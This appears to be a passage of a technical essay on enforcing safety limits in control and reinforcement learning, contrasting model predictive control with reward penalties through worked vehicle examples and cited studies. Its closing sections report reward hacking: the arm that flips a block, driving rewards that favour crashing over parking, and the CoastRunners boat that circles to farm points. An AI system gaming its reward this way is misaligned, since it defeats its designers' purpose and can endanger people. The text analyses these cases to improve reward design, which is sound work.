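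Tube MPC, a common form of robust MPC, allows for such errors in advance. Suppose wind and slopes can change the vehicle's acceleration by up to w in either direction. A simple feedback controller corrects the planned acceleration by 0.5 m/s² for every 1 m/s of speed error. The speed error then never exceeds 2w, so the actual speed stays inside a band, or tube, around the planned speed. The planner therefore uses a speed limit of 10 − 2w. It also limits the planned acceleration to 2 − w, because the feedback controller may need up to w. If the real disturbance stays within w, the vehicle obeys the original limits.

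| Largest disturbance (m/s²) | Planned speed limit (m/s) | Planned acceleration limit (m/s²) | Time for 100 m (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 15.0 |
| 0.2 | 9.6 | 1.8 | 15.8 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 20.5 |

The times don't include the margin needed to stop exactly at the mark. At a disturbance of 2 m/s², the feedback controller might need all the available acceleration, so no plan is feasible. The same restrictions apply on a calm day, because the planner has to allow for the worst wind on every run.

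Stochastic MPC allows violations with a small probability, so it can plan closer to the limit. If the speed error has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, a planned limit of 9.77 m/s keeps the vehicle below 10 m/s with about 99% probability at each step, but the probability over a whole run is lower. These probabilities are correct only if the assumed distribution is correct, and its extremes are usually the hardest part to estimate.

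Liniger and Lygeros used the robust approach to handle the error introduced by their grid. A real car is almost never exactly on a grid point, so they treated the difference as a disturbance chosen by an opponent to push the car off the track. The resulting set of safe states was smaller, and the cars drove more safely with slightly longer lap times.

An engineer without a good model can fit one to data. *Online Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (van Niekerk, Damianou and Rosman, 2020) describes a method that learns a model while the system is running and uses it in a planner with hard constraints. The planner can handle a learned model like any other, but the constraints apply to predictions that may be poor where the system has collected little data.

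Other people and machines are often the hardest part to model. During each solve, MacLin and colleagues' planner treats every obstacle as fixed at the position where the robot last saw it. The robot had no collisions in 50 simulated runs among stationary obstacles. When the obstacles moved, it collided in 9 of 50 runs, although every plan met its clearance constraint at every instant. In five of those scenes, every planner in the comparison had a collision, so those collisions may have been unavoidable. The other four, and contacts in 2 of 22 runs with a real robot, probably happened because obstacles moved between plans.

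Limiting the robot to 1.5 m/s in every direction helped less than one might expect. The robot avoided those four collisions but had others, for a total of 10.

Moving obstacles also break the argument for recursive feasibility, because the rest of a plan that was safe even 30 ms ago may now pass through an obstacle. Benders and colleagues say that a proof then needs an assumption about the surroundings. One can assume that the obstacles will avoid the robot or, more commonly, that the engineer knows a region containing each obstacle's future positions. For a pedestrian who could walk in any direction, that region soon covers the whole pavement.

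### When the solver fails or runs out of time

A controller that replans ten times a second has 0.1 s to compute each solution. Most of these problems are nonconvex, so the solver may find a poor local solution, or none, even when good ones exist.

Dirckx, Swevers and Decré (2026), in *Accelerated Spline-Based Time-Optimal Motion Planning with Continuous Safety Guarantees*, measured the trade-off between speed and reliability in their two planning methods, using 200 problems for each number of obstacles. Both keep the robot clear of obstacles at every instant by placing a straight line between the robot and each obstacle. The slower method optimizes the lines together with the trajectory. From one obstacle to eight, its median solution time rose from 36 ms to 204 ms, long enough for the robot to travel 2 m at full speed. It solved 99% of the problems with eight obstacles. The faster method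 computes the lines separately and needed only 84 ms for eight obstacles, but its success rate fell from 100% to 87%, largely because it got stuck in poor local solutions.

Stopping the solver early is another way to save time. Van Niekerk and colleagues capped the number of iterations, and in their racing example the unfinished plan was still close to the best one over a short distance. But an interrupted plan may still contain a jump in position or a speed above 10 m/s, so the controller has to check the plan for both before using it.

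If a new solution is late or invalid, recursive feasibility lets the vehicle continue with its previous plan and then brake, which the terminal constraint makes possible. The vehicle loses some performance but stays within its limits, as long as the model and the surroundings haven't changed. MacLin and colleagues' robot follows its old plan during every solve, and the solver starts from the robot's predicted state at the time the new plan will be ready. On the robot's own computer, the median solve took 16 ms, but one in twenty took more than 38 ms.

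### Softened constraints

Without a fallback, an infeasible problem leaves the controller with no control to apply. Engineers therefore often soften the state constraints. They keep the control bounds hard, because a motor can't exceed its maximum torque anyway, but replace the speed limit with

vₖ ≤ 10 + εₖ, with εₖ ≥ 0

and add ρ times the sum of the excesses εₖ to the cost. If the vehicle is already doing 10.1 m/s because of a gust, the problem still has a solution, and with a large enough ρ the solution slows the vehicle down.

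This is a penalty, and someone has to choose ρ. In the simple version of the vehicle's problem with a single peak speed v, the solver now minimizes

v/2 + 100/v + ρ max(0, v − 10)

With ρ = 0.3, the best speed is 11.2 m/s. With any ρ above 0.5, it is exactly 10 m/s. The threshold is the multiplier of the hard constraint, 0.5 s per m/s, because exceeding the limit improves the objective only if the penalty is smaller than the time saved. Elango and colleagues prove more generally that, for convex problems, a penalty of this kind gives the same solutions as the hard constraint if the penalty's weight exceeds the largest multiplier.

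A weight of 1 works on the shorter road, but on a 200 m road the multiplier is 1.5, so the same weight produces a speed of 11.5 m/s. The engineer therefore needs a weight large enough for every situation the vehicle will meet, but a very large weight can slow the solver.

Softening constraints also weakens the safety proofs. For example, the safety theorem in *OcclusionCBF* doesn't cover the paper's variant that softens only the terminal constraint and keeps the collision constraints hard.

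Still, softened MPC keeps some advantages over an ordinary penalty. The excess remains a separate number for each time step, so the controller can raise an alarm when a plan contains any excess. The controller can also avoid choosing ρ if it solves two problems in every time step instead of one, first for the smallest possible excess and then for the lowest cost at that excess. Blackmore and colleagues used the same order for a lander that couldn't reach its target.

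### Which tasks meet these conditions

Powered descent on Mars meets most of these conditions. One plan covers the whole task and ends with the lander at rest on the ground, so there is no dead end beyond the planning horizon. Engineers know the gravity, the mass and the engine limits well, the thin air has little effect, no other moving objects are nearby, and the problem is nearly convex. Racing a model car alone on a known track is also a good fit. Reiter and colleagues say more generally that MPC suits systems for which measurements are scarce and expensive but an optimizer can handle the equations.

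Contact is harder to handle because forces change abruptly when a foot lands or a gripper closes on a cup, and the equations differ before and after. The solver has to choose which contacts to make and in what order, which creates many local solutions, and a small error in timing can cause a large error in force. MacLin and colleagues avoid these problems by planning only the motion of the robot's body and leaving its legs to a separate controller, so their guarantee doesn't cover whether the robot falls over.

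When a robot relies on cameras, software must turn pixels into the distances that a clearance constraint needs. In MacLin and colleagues' system, a separate program groups the points from five depth cameras into circles, and the planner keeps the robot clear of the circles. If that program misses a glass door, the optimization problem doesn't include the door. The engineer may also have no usable equations for cloth, loose soil or a tyre on ice, or have an error bound so wide that the tightened limits leave no room to move.

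MacLin and colleagues write that learned policies can react directly to raw sensor data and handle terrain that is hard to describe geometrically, but that training only encourages them to avoid collisions. In standard reinforcement learning, that encouragement has to come from the reward.

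## Constraints written as penalties in the reward

A designer who writes a limit into the reward as a penalty must choose the penalty's form and weight, train a policy, and check how it behaves. The trained policy will tend to exceed the limit wherever doing so gains more reward than the penalty takes away. A fixed penalty can reproduce a constraint exactly, but only if it has a suitable form and a large enough weight.

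### Three charges for speeding

Suppose the vehicle's reward is −1 for every second until it stands still at the 100 m mark, minus a charge for exceeding 10 m/s. Every cost is then in seconds. Suppose also that training finds the best policy for this reward, which real training may not. The charge could take any of these forms, each with a weight w:

- linear: w for each m/s of excess, in every second
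- quadratic: w times the square of the excess, in every second
- flat: w for every second above the limit, whatever the excess

At 10 m/s, each metre takes 0.1 s. At a higher speed v, the linear charge brings the cost of each metre to

(1 + w(v − 10)) / v

With w = 0.1, this is 0.1 s at every speed above the limit, so speeding makes no difference to the total. With a larger w, the total is lowest at 10 m/s, so the vehicle keeps to the limit. With a smaller w, the total for each metre falls as speed rises, so the vehicle reaches 14.14 m/s, just as it would without a limit. Because the driving changes only when w crosses 0.1, a designer who raises w from 0.01 to 0.09 sees no change and could easily conclude that penalties don't work.

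The quadratic charge has a gradual effect. The cost of each metre is lowest at

v = √(100 + 1/w)

which is 10.49 m/s at w = 0.1 and 10.05 m/s at w = 1. No finite weight brings it down to 10 m/s.

With a flat penalty of w for each second above the limit, the comparison has to cover the whole run. Obeying the limit takes 15 s. Driving flat out takes 14.14 s, of which 4.14 s is above the limit, so time plus penalty comes to 14.14 + 4.14w. Driving flat out therefore gives the lower total if w is below about 0.207. Slight speeding is never worthwhile here, because the penalty for a second at 10.1 m/s is the same as for a second at 14 m/s. If the vehicle speeds at all, it goes as fast as it can, which also shortens the violation.

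| Weight w | Top speed, linear charge (m/s) | Top speed, quadratic charge (m/s) | Top speed, flat charge (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14.14 | 10.95 | 14.14 |
| 0.1 | anything from 10 to 14.14 | 10.49 | 14.14 |
| 0.15 | 10 | 10.33 | 14.14 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 10.20 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10.05 | 10 |

### The exact penalty theorem

The linear charge is an exact penalty, like the one in a softened constraint: at a large enough finite weight, it gives the same solutions as the constraint. Take a convex problem that minimizes J(z) subject to gⱼ(z) ≤ 0 for every j, with lowest cost J* and multipliers μⱼ. Now drop the constraints and minimize

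J(z) + w Σ max(0, gⱼ(z))

instead. If w is larger than every μⱼ, the two problems have the same solutions.

The proof is short. In a convex problem, the KKT conditions imply that J(z) + Σ μⱼgⱼ(z) is at least J* for every z. Since gⱼ(z) is never larger than max(0, gⱼ(z)), it follows that

J(z) + w Σ max(0, gⱼ(z)) ≥ J* + Σ (w − μⱼ) max(0, gⱼ(z))

If z breaks any constraint, the right-hand side is larger than J*, so z can't be the best solution.

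For the vehicle, the multiplier of the speed limit was 0.05 s per m/s for each half-second of cruising, or 0.1 s per m/s for each second. This is the weight at which the optimal solution under the linear penalty switches from breaking the limit to obeying it. Kerrigan and Maciejowski's *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (2000) was an early application of such penalties to predictive control. When a problem has several constraints, each can have its own weight. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) gives the threshold for each weight as the largest value its constraint's multiplier reaches at any time. At the threshold, the constrained solution is still optimal, but others may tie with it, as they do for the vehicle at w = 0.1.

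A quadratic penalty can't be exact if the limit costs anything to obey. Its slope is zero at the limit, so the first tiny bit of excess is almost free, while the time it saves is not tiny in comparison. The excess therefore grows until the slope of the penalty, 2w times the excess, equals the multiplier. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, prove that for large weights the remaining violation is approximately

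μ / (2w)

For the vehicle, this gives 0.05 m/s at w = 1, in line with the exact result. Halving the violation requires doubling the weight. A designer who can accept a small excess can also set a slightly lower limit in the reward, but needs to know μ to calculate how much lower.

The theorem doesn't apply to a fixed penalty, which jumps from zero to w at the limit and so makes the problem nonconvex. Fixed penalties are common in reinforcement learning, where the program often records only whether the system violated a limit.

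### Safe value functions

Designers often go further and end the run at the first violation, with a single penalty p. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) worked out how large this penalty must be. They consider a deterministic system with a set of failure states that it must never enter. A value function gives the best return available from each state. They call it safe if every policy that achieves these returns avoids failure from every viable state and has the highest return of all policies that avoid failure. Their main theorem is that every penalty above some finite threshold p* produces a safe value function.

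The argument rests on the viable set. A system that starts in this set can only fail by first leaving it, and once outside it will fail within some maximum number of steps, T, whatever the controller does. The penalty therefore reduces the return from every state outside the set, but leaves the return of a safe policy unchanged. If p is large enough, the best return outside is worse than the worst return inside, and leaving is never worthwhile. In discrete time, a sufficient threshold is

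p* = [R_U (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min] / γᵀ

R_U is the largest reward per step available outside the viable set, so the first term is an upper bound on the reward the system can collect before it fails. R_out is the largest reward for a step that ends outside the set, and R_in is the smallest for a step that ends inside. V_min is the lowest return that the best safe policy obtains from any viable state.

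Dividing by γᵀ compensates for discounting, because the penalty may come up to T steps after the mistake. This can make the threshold very large. Suppose the vehicle is heading for a wall at 10 m/s and is just too close to stop. It can brake for almost 5 s, or 50 steps of 0.1 s, before it hits the wall. With γ = 0.9, a penalty 50 steps away counts for 1/194 of its nominal size.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the effect with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, which takes up to 5 s, but gains 1 point per second while falling off the edge. With rewards discounted by a factor of e per second, the penalty must exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 s and 295 if it lasts 5 s. They recommend penalizing the earliest state from which failure is certain. For the vehicle, that would mean penalizing v² > 4d instead of the crash, and doing so requires knowing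 the viable set.

The necessary penalty also depends on the rest of the reward. In a second example, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If its only reward is 1 point for being at the target orbit, at rest relative to it, any positive penalty is enough, because no satellite that is bound to fail can collect the reward. A reward of 1 point whenever the satellite is near the right altitude may be easier to learn from, but a satellite can also collect it on the way to failure, and the necessary penalty rises to 111. If the reward instead subtracts points for high speed and for using the thruster, the necessary penalty is 136.

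Such negative rewards cause trouble because a failed run stops losing points. The vehicle loses 1 point per second, so if exceeding 10 m/s ends its run, it avoids any further loss by breaking the limit. It reaches 10 m/s after 5 s and needs 10 s more to finish, so without discounting it will stay within the limit only if p is larger than 10. If it starts at 10 m/s, finishing takes 12.5 s, so p must be larger than 12.5. On a 200 m road, the thresholds are 20 and 22.5.

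Under the theorem's assumptions, an ordinary reward can express a limit that must hold at every moment, so a speed limit is not in itself a counterexample to the reward hypothesis. But the assumptions are restrictive. They require deterministic dynamics, although Massiani and colleagues expect the result to extend to disturbances that some policy can always withstand. If no policy can rule out failure, they expect penalties to make the policy worse at the original task.

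The theorem also applies only when the allowed risk is zero. A designer who would accept a failure probability of 10% can't reliably obtain it with a penalty. In the paper's example, the agent chooses between a safe action and one that earns a reward and then fails. It always takes the unsafe action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, the two actions have the same value, so a policy that always fails scores as well as one that fails 10% of the time.

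Finally, the proof treats the values of different states as independent, like entries in a lookup table. A neural network shares its parameters among all states, so lowering its value estimates outside the viable set can also change those inside it. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough for neural networks, which almost every large application uses.

One widely used kind of learning algorithm, which includes soft actor-critic, rewards the policy for varying its actions, in addition to the task reward. In a follow-up, *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) show that no finite penalty is then exact, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability, including the unsafe ones. A large enough penalty makes the unsafe actions as improbable as the designer likes. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most probable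 action in each viable state is safe, so a designer can train the random policy and deploy the version that always takes its most probable action.

Rewarding variety in actions also keeps the policy away from limits, because states near a limit offer fewer safe actions. In experiments on a simulated pendulum and a hopping robot, policies trained with a greater reward for variety withstood stronger random disturbances to their actions. But a greater reward for variety also requires a larger penalty, and it made the hopping robot move more slowly or, in some cases, stand still.

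### Why the right weight is hard to find

All of these thresholds depend on things that a designer using reinforcement learning may not know. If the vehicle can accelerate and brake at 3 m/s² instead of 2, the threshold for the flat charge rises from 0.207 to 0.366. A designer who assumed 2 m/s² and set the charge at 0.25 would get a vehicle that reaches 17.3 m/s.

Designers of predictive controllers also generally don't know the largest multiplier in advance and treat the weight as a setting to tune, according to *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013). Unlike a model-free learner, however, they have equations from which they may be able to compute a bound. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) describes how to compute a conservative bound for its linear systems by solving a finite number of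 linear programs.

As with softened constraints, one weight also has to suit every situation. With a flat charge of 0.3, the vehicle obeys the limit on a 100 m road but reaches 20 m/s on a 200 m road, where the threshold is 0.5. The linear charge is better because its threshold is 0.1 on both roads, but that threshold would rise to 0.2 for a limit of 5 m/s. It would also double if the designer deducted 2 points per second instead of 1. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) found a similar dependence in a small test world with holes, where reducing the cost assigned to a hole meant that a larger weight was needed to get similar behaviour.

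Hajieghrary and colleagues measured how long a weight remains valid in simulated driving. Their planner solves a new problem ten times a second and ranks its rules strictly, with safety above traffic law and traffic law above comfort. They calculated which weights make a weighted sum give the same plan as the strict ranking. No weight was valid at every sampled moment of a drive, and a valid weight typically stopped being valid by the next sample. Ranking several rules is harder than enforcing one limit, because a weight can also be too large and let a minor rule outweigh a major one. But this planner had a model and could recalculate its weights, whereas a policy trained on a fixed reward has one set of weights for every state.

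Even with only one limit, where the theorem permits any penalty weight above the threshold, a huge weight is a poor choice when learning from samples. Suppose a policy crashes in one run out of 1,000 and the penalty is 1,000 points, so the average penalty is 1 point per run. If the program updates the policy after every 100 runs, about 90% of the batches contain no crash, and the penalty doesn't appear in their rewards. Most of the others contain one crash, so the average penalty appears to be 10 points per run. Raising the penalty to 10,000 points leaves the crash-free batches unchanged and makes the sudden corrections from the remaining batches ten times as large.

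*CSPO* (2026), a paper on a constrained learning algorithm, warns that large penalty weights can increase the variance of policy updates in this way and lead to overly cautious behaviour. Massiani and colleagues mention poor exploration as another risk and advise using the smallest sufficient penalty. The designer therefore has to search for a threshold of unknown size, if possible by starting above it and lowering the penalty.

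Trajectory optimization solvers adjust the multipliers during the solve, so the designer doesn't have to search for penalty weights. With a fixed reward, the designer has to adjust the weights and train another policy for each new weight.

### Grid searches over the weights

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly this search becomes impractical. They were working on video game characters at Ubisoft's research laboratory. In their test task, a character has to reach a goal while meeting up to three requirements: looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time, and having energy left 99% of the time. These requirements only limit how often violations occur, so they are softer than the vehicle's speed limit.

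The reward consisted of points for approaching and reaching the goal, minus a fixed penalty for each time step in which the character failed to meet a requirement. Roy and colleagues tried every combination of seven weights for each penalty, ranging from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained each policy for 3 million steps and tested it on 1,000 runs.

| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
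|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | all met the requirement, and many also did well at the task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did well at the task |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | none met all three requirements and did well at the task |

The first requirement hardly interferes with reaching the goal, so almost any weight works. Lava often lies in the way, and the character walks through it if the weight on avoiding it is too low and neglects the goal if the weight is too high. One of the two successful combinations had weights of 0.1 and 2, and the other had weights of 0.25 and 1. The largest search used more than a billion training steps, and a fourth requirement would have raised the number of runs to 2,401.

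These results don't prove that no suitable weights exist for three requirements. Seven values per weight make a coarse grid, and a better search or an expert's guess might have found a good combination between its points. Roy and colleagues also note that deep reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to find the best policy even for a correct reward, so some of the 343 combinations may have been adequate in theory but failed in training. Part of the practical difficulty is that a designer can't easily tell whether the weights or the training caused a failure. Roy and colleagues instead had the program learn the weights, as multipliers in a constrained Markov decision process.

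### A violation that a larger penalty did not cure

When a trained policy breaks a limit, the cause may not be the penalty's weight. One example is a simulation study by Wang and colleagues on shutting down a tokamak, in which the policy had to reduce the plasma current of SPARC, a planned fusion machine, from 8.7 million amperes to below 2 million while keeping eight quantities within limits. The reward combined a point for reaching the target current, a smaller term for approaching it, and a penalty for each of the eight limits.

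The penalty is based on the logarithmic barrier used in interior-point solvers, but it is capped because an infinite penalty would disrupt learning. A run that crosses the limit therefore loses only a finite amount of reward.

Wang and colleagues also gave the policy the limits as inputs and varied them during training. An operator can then tighten a limit and get a new trajectory within seconds, without retraining the policy. Most of the trajectories stayed within their limits. With strict settings, however, a measure of how current is distributed in the plasma slightly exceeded its limit at the end of the shutdown. The policy also had difficulty with the limit on how fast the plasma's stored energy may change, even after they increased the penalty.

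They hypothesize that the strict limit was physically impossible to meet in some cases, because the plasma abruptly loses energy when it changes from one confinement state to another. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the penalty might still have been too small or training might have settled on a poor policy. If no policy can satisfy a limit, increasing the penalty makes every policy score worse without producing a safe one. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which uses a growing penalty to train language models, therefore has to assume that at least one policy satisfies the constraint.

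If the tokamak problem were convex, a solver would have determined whether the constraints could be met, as one did for the Mars lander that couldn't reach its target. Because the tokamak's equations aren't convex, a general solver might also have failed without answering that question. But it would have reported the failure, whereas a learning program returns a policy and a score whether or not the policy meets the constraints.

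In the later experiment on a real tokamak, Wang and colleagues found a different cause for a violation. One planned shutdown ended with the plasma vertically unstable. The plan was acceptable as designed, but a small error in the distance between the plasma and the inner wall increased the instability about tenfold. After they added random errors of this kind to the training simulator, similar errors occurred in a later shutdown without the increase in instability. A larger penalty in the old simulator would probably not have helped, because that simulator left out these errors.

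### The case for penalties

Despite these difficulties, penalties remain popular because they are simple. A designer can add one term to the reward and use any standard learning algorithm, without a separate safety component. Penalties can also work well. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in which penalty methods found useful policies that met the constraints and outperformed algorithms designed for constrained learning.

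Some recent work tries to avoid guessing the weight. In *ROSARL* (2023), the agent estimates a sufficient penalty during training from the returns it currently expects. The required size depends on how much control the agent has over what happens and on how long a run can last. The paper proves that the exact penalty leads to behaviour that minimizes the probability of reaching an unsafe state, though this probability may still be above zero if the environment is random.

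*Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* derives explicit bounds for a task that ends when the system reaches its goal, breaks a limit or runs out of time. Let α be the reward for reaching the goal, λ the penalty for breaking a limit, and m the weight on the running cost. The total running cost of a run that reaches its goal and obeys the limits is at most τ. Without discounting or a guiding reward, the best policy for the reward is also the best for the constrained problem if

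λ > α and α > mτ

The first condition gives any run that breaks a limit a negative score, even if it reaches the goal at the same moment. The second gives every successful run a positive score, because the reward for reaching the goal is larger than the total running cost. For the vehicle, the running cost is 1 point per second. If a cautious policy that obeys the limit takes at most 20 s, the designer could choose α = 21 and λ = 22. The best legal run, which takes 15 s, then scores 21 − 15 = 6, while a run that breaks the limit after 5 s scores −22 − 5 = −27.

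Finding τ is difficult because it requires a policy that already satisfies the constraints. To obtain one, the paper first trains a policy to reach the goal as quickly as possible without the state constraints, then trains it again with them. It uses the resulting policy to estimate τ and to initialize the final training, since learning from scratch without a guiding reward would be very slow. In simulations with several moving agents, this procedure met the constraints more often than training with the simulator's original reward or with randomly weighted rewards.

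So the designer no longer has to guess the weights, but has to solve two simpler problems first. The theorem also assumes dynamics without noise and an optimal policy. The bounds apply only to the weights, so they don't help if a reward term measures the wrong thing.

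## Reward hacking when safety is a term in the reward

A reward that includes safety as a term puts it on the same scale as the designer's other goals, so points earned elsewhere can make up for a safety violation. Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward as written while defeating its designer's purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block over instead of stacking it. The learning algorithm worked correctly, because it found a high-scoring solution. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, dislike the term "reward hacking" because it blames the program for a mistake in the reward.

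### Three causes of an unsafe policy

Suppose a trained vehicle reaches 14.14 m/s although its speed limit is 10 m/s. If the penalty is a flat 0.1 for every second above the limit, this run earns a higher reward than the run that obeys the limit, so this is reward hacking.

With a penalty of 1, the lawful run earns the highest reward, so a vehicle that still speeds has not been trained well enough. A vehicle can also speed because the reward omits a limit. If the road passes a school with a limit of 5 m/s and nobody put that limit into the reward, the vehicle will drive past at 10 m/s without exploiting anything.

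To find the cause, a designer can compare the return of the run that broke the limit with the return of the same run changed just enough to remove the violation. Knox and colleagues recommend this comparison for finding loopholes. If the safe version scores higher, the fault lies in the training. If the unsafe version scores higher, the designer has to check whether the reward includes the limit. Krakovna and colleagues also count omissions as specification gaming, but the distinction between an omitted limit and one included in the reward matters when comparing reward-based learning with trajectory optimization. In trajectory optimization, an engineer who leaves the school out of the constraints also gets a plan that passes it at 10 m/s, however good the solver is.

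*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) applied a similar test to a benchmark for simulated humanoid robots. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and two raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. To check whether the training was the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both scored about as well as the trained ones, so the fault was in the reward.

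### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues looked for such faults in published work on autonomous driving. They collected every paper they could find on reinforcement learning for driving from the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from respected driving venues, for a total of 19. They arbitrarily chose 10 for close study and wrote to the researchers for missing details. Only one of the 10 papers had fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run.

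They then compared two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the car to stay parked. One of the 10 tasks doesn't seem to allow collisions, which leaves nine rewards, and seven of these give the crash the higher return. Here are six of the nine:

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
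| City driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| City driving with a motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the crash among pedestrians, Knox and colleagues print −516, but the reward's formula gives −2,342, and their later results agree with that figure.)

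The reward for city driving in CARLA gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for wrecking the car completely. A wreck therefore cancels the reward for 0.02 mm of progress.

These returns are estimates, because Knox and colleagues had to assume many of the speeds and route lengths. One of the seven rewards comes from a racing video game, which they say shouldn't be held to road safety standards. The table implies that, under the seven rewards, a car scores better by driving than by staying parked, even if it crashes on every trip. Arriving still scores highest in every row, so the table doesn't imply that the best policy crashes on purpose.

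### How many crashes a reward accepts

The other two rewards prefer parking to a certain crash, but they may still accept a high risk of one. Knox and colleagues measure this with an indifference point, the probability p of arriving at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p G(arrive) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Rearranging gives

p/(1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrive) − G(parked)]

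The left-hand side is the number of successful trips for each crash. A successful trip covers the whole route, of length L, and a trip with a crash covers half of it. The distance driven per crash at the indifference point is therefore

D = L [p/(1 − p) + ½]

Suppose a designer gives 1 point for arriving, −10 for a crash and 0 for staying parked, on a route of 1 km. Then p is 10/11, or 10 successful trips for each crash, and D is 10.5 km. A car that crashes once every 11 km therefore scores better by driving than by staying parked, even though the penalty is ten times as large as the reward for arriving and people would not tolerate that crash rate on any road.

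The published reward for crossing an intersection accepts a crash every 0.11 km, and the one for driving among pedestrians accepts a crash every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States crashes by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would accept a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as this estimate. The comparison is rough, partly because the human figures count only crashes reported to the police, but the error would have to be about 2,000-fold to reverse it.

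The same check works on newer rewards. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a car-like robot to get out of dead ends, with 500 points for reaching the goal, −100 for a minor collision and −500 for a crash. The paper explains that these numbers make safety dominate, and they are larger than the small rewards for movement. But if we leave out the movement rewards, a robot that crashes once for every success averages 0, the same score as a robot that stays still.

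*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) generalises the idea from a few chosen trips to a measure of how well a reward's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's. The measure's reliability depends on the quality of the preferences the person gives.

### Why designers don't just raise the penalty

If the designer wants at least 500,000 km per crash on the 1 km route, the formula gives a crash penalty of 499,999.5 points, compared with 1 point for arriving.

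That penalty is correct, but learning from it is very hard. A beginner's policy that crashes on one trip in 100 has an expected return of about −5,000 per trip, while staying parked returns 0. Even if training makes the policy a hundred times safer, with one crash in 10,000 trips, its expected return is still about −49. Almost every policy the program can reach scores worse than staying parked, so the program learns to stay parked and gains no driving experience.

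The estimates also have to be extremely accurate. An error of two in a million in the estimated probability of a crash changes the expected return by 1 point, which equals the reward for arriving. Testing the policy takes a lot of driving too. A policy that crashes on average once every 500,000 km still has a 5% chance of driving 1.5 million km without a crash, so a tester needs about that many crash-free kilometres to be 95% confident that the policy meets the standard.

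Knox and colleagues accept that a large penalty can leave the car parked, but they don't think this justifies a lenient reward. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or training with a small penalty and gradually raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The small penalty is temporary, and the final reward still reflects how much risk is acceptable.

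A penalty given only when a collision ends the run is hard to learn from, because it comes late and gives little information about which earlier choice caused the collision. *Learning Speed Adaptation for Flight in Clutter* (2024) therefore adds a penalty for flying a drone fast wherever a hand-written rule classifies the surroundings as dangerous. This makes learning efficient, but the designer has to get another reward term right.

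### Ending a run to escape its penalties

If a collision ends the run, a policy can avoid further losses by crashing, just as the vehicle can by breaking its limit when the penalty is too small. *ReBound* (2026), on agile driving, traces this to the standard calculation of an action's value, which counts only the immediate reward when there is a collision and ignores everything that would have followed.

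*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, isolates the effect in a world with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the run. It should keep alternating if each step earns +1 and leave at once if each step earns −1.

Safety penalties often make the total future reward negative, so an agent can score higher by ending the episode early. Suppose a car loses 2 points per second for driving close to other traffic and has 30 s of traffic ahead. If a crash ends the episode and the penalty for crashing is less than 60 points, the car scores higher by crashing immediately. Raising the penalty for driving close to others makes this worse unless the designer also raises the penalty for crashing.

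Published rewards have this weakness. In the audit's reward for city driving with a motion planner, a car loses 50 points for a collision and 50 for running out of time, but it also loses about 10 points per second while stationary. A car that can't reach its destination therefore scores higher by crashing than by waiting. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) deducts 10 points for failing to make progress but only 1 + v for a collision at v metres per second, so on these terms a crash at 2 m/s loses 3 points and scores higher than standing still. (The paper's formula for leaving the lane adds 20 to 25 points instead of deducting them, presumably a misprint.) These calculations show what the rewards encourage, not that a car learned to crash on purpose, and the rewards' other terms could change the result.

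### Collecting the same points again

Circling is much better documented. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained on CoastRunners, a boat racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI had assumed a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the program learned to turn the boat in a wide circle in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

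This reward has no term for fire or collisions, so the damage to the boat reflects an omission. The circling was reward hacking, because the points for targets were supposed to measure progress in the race.

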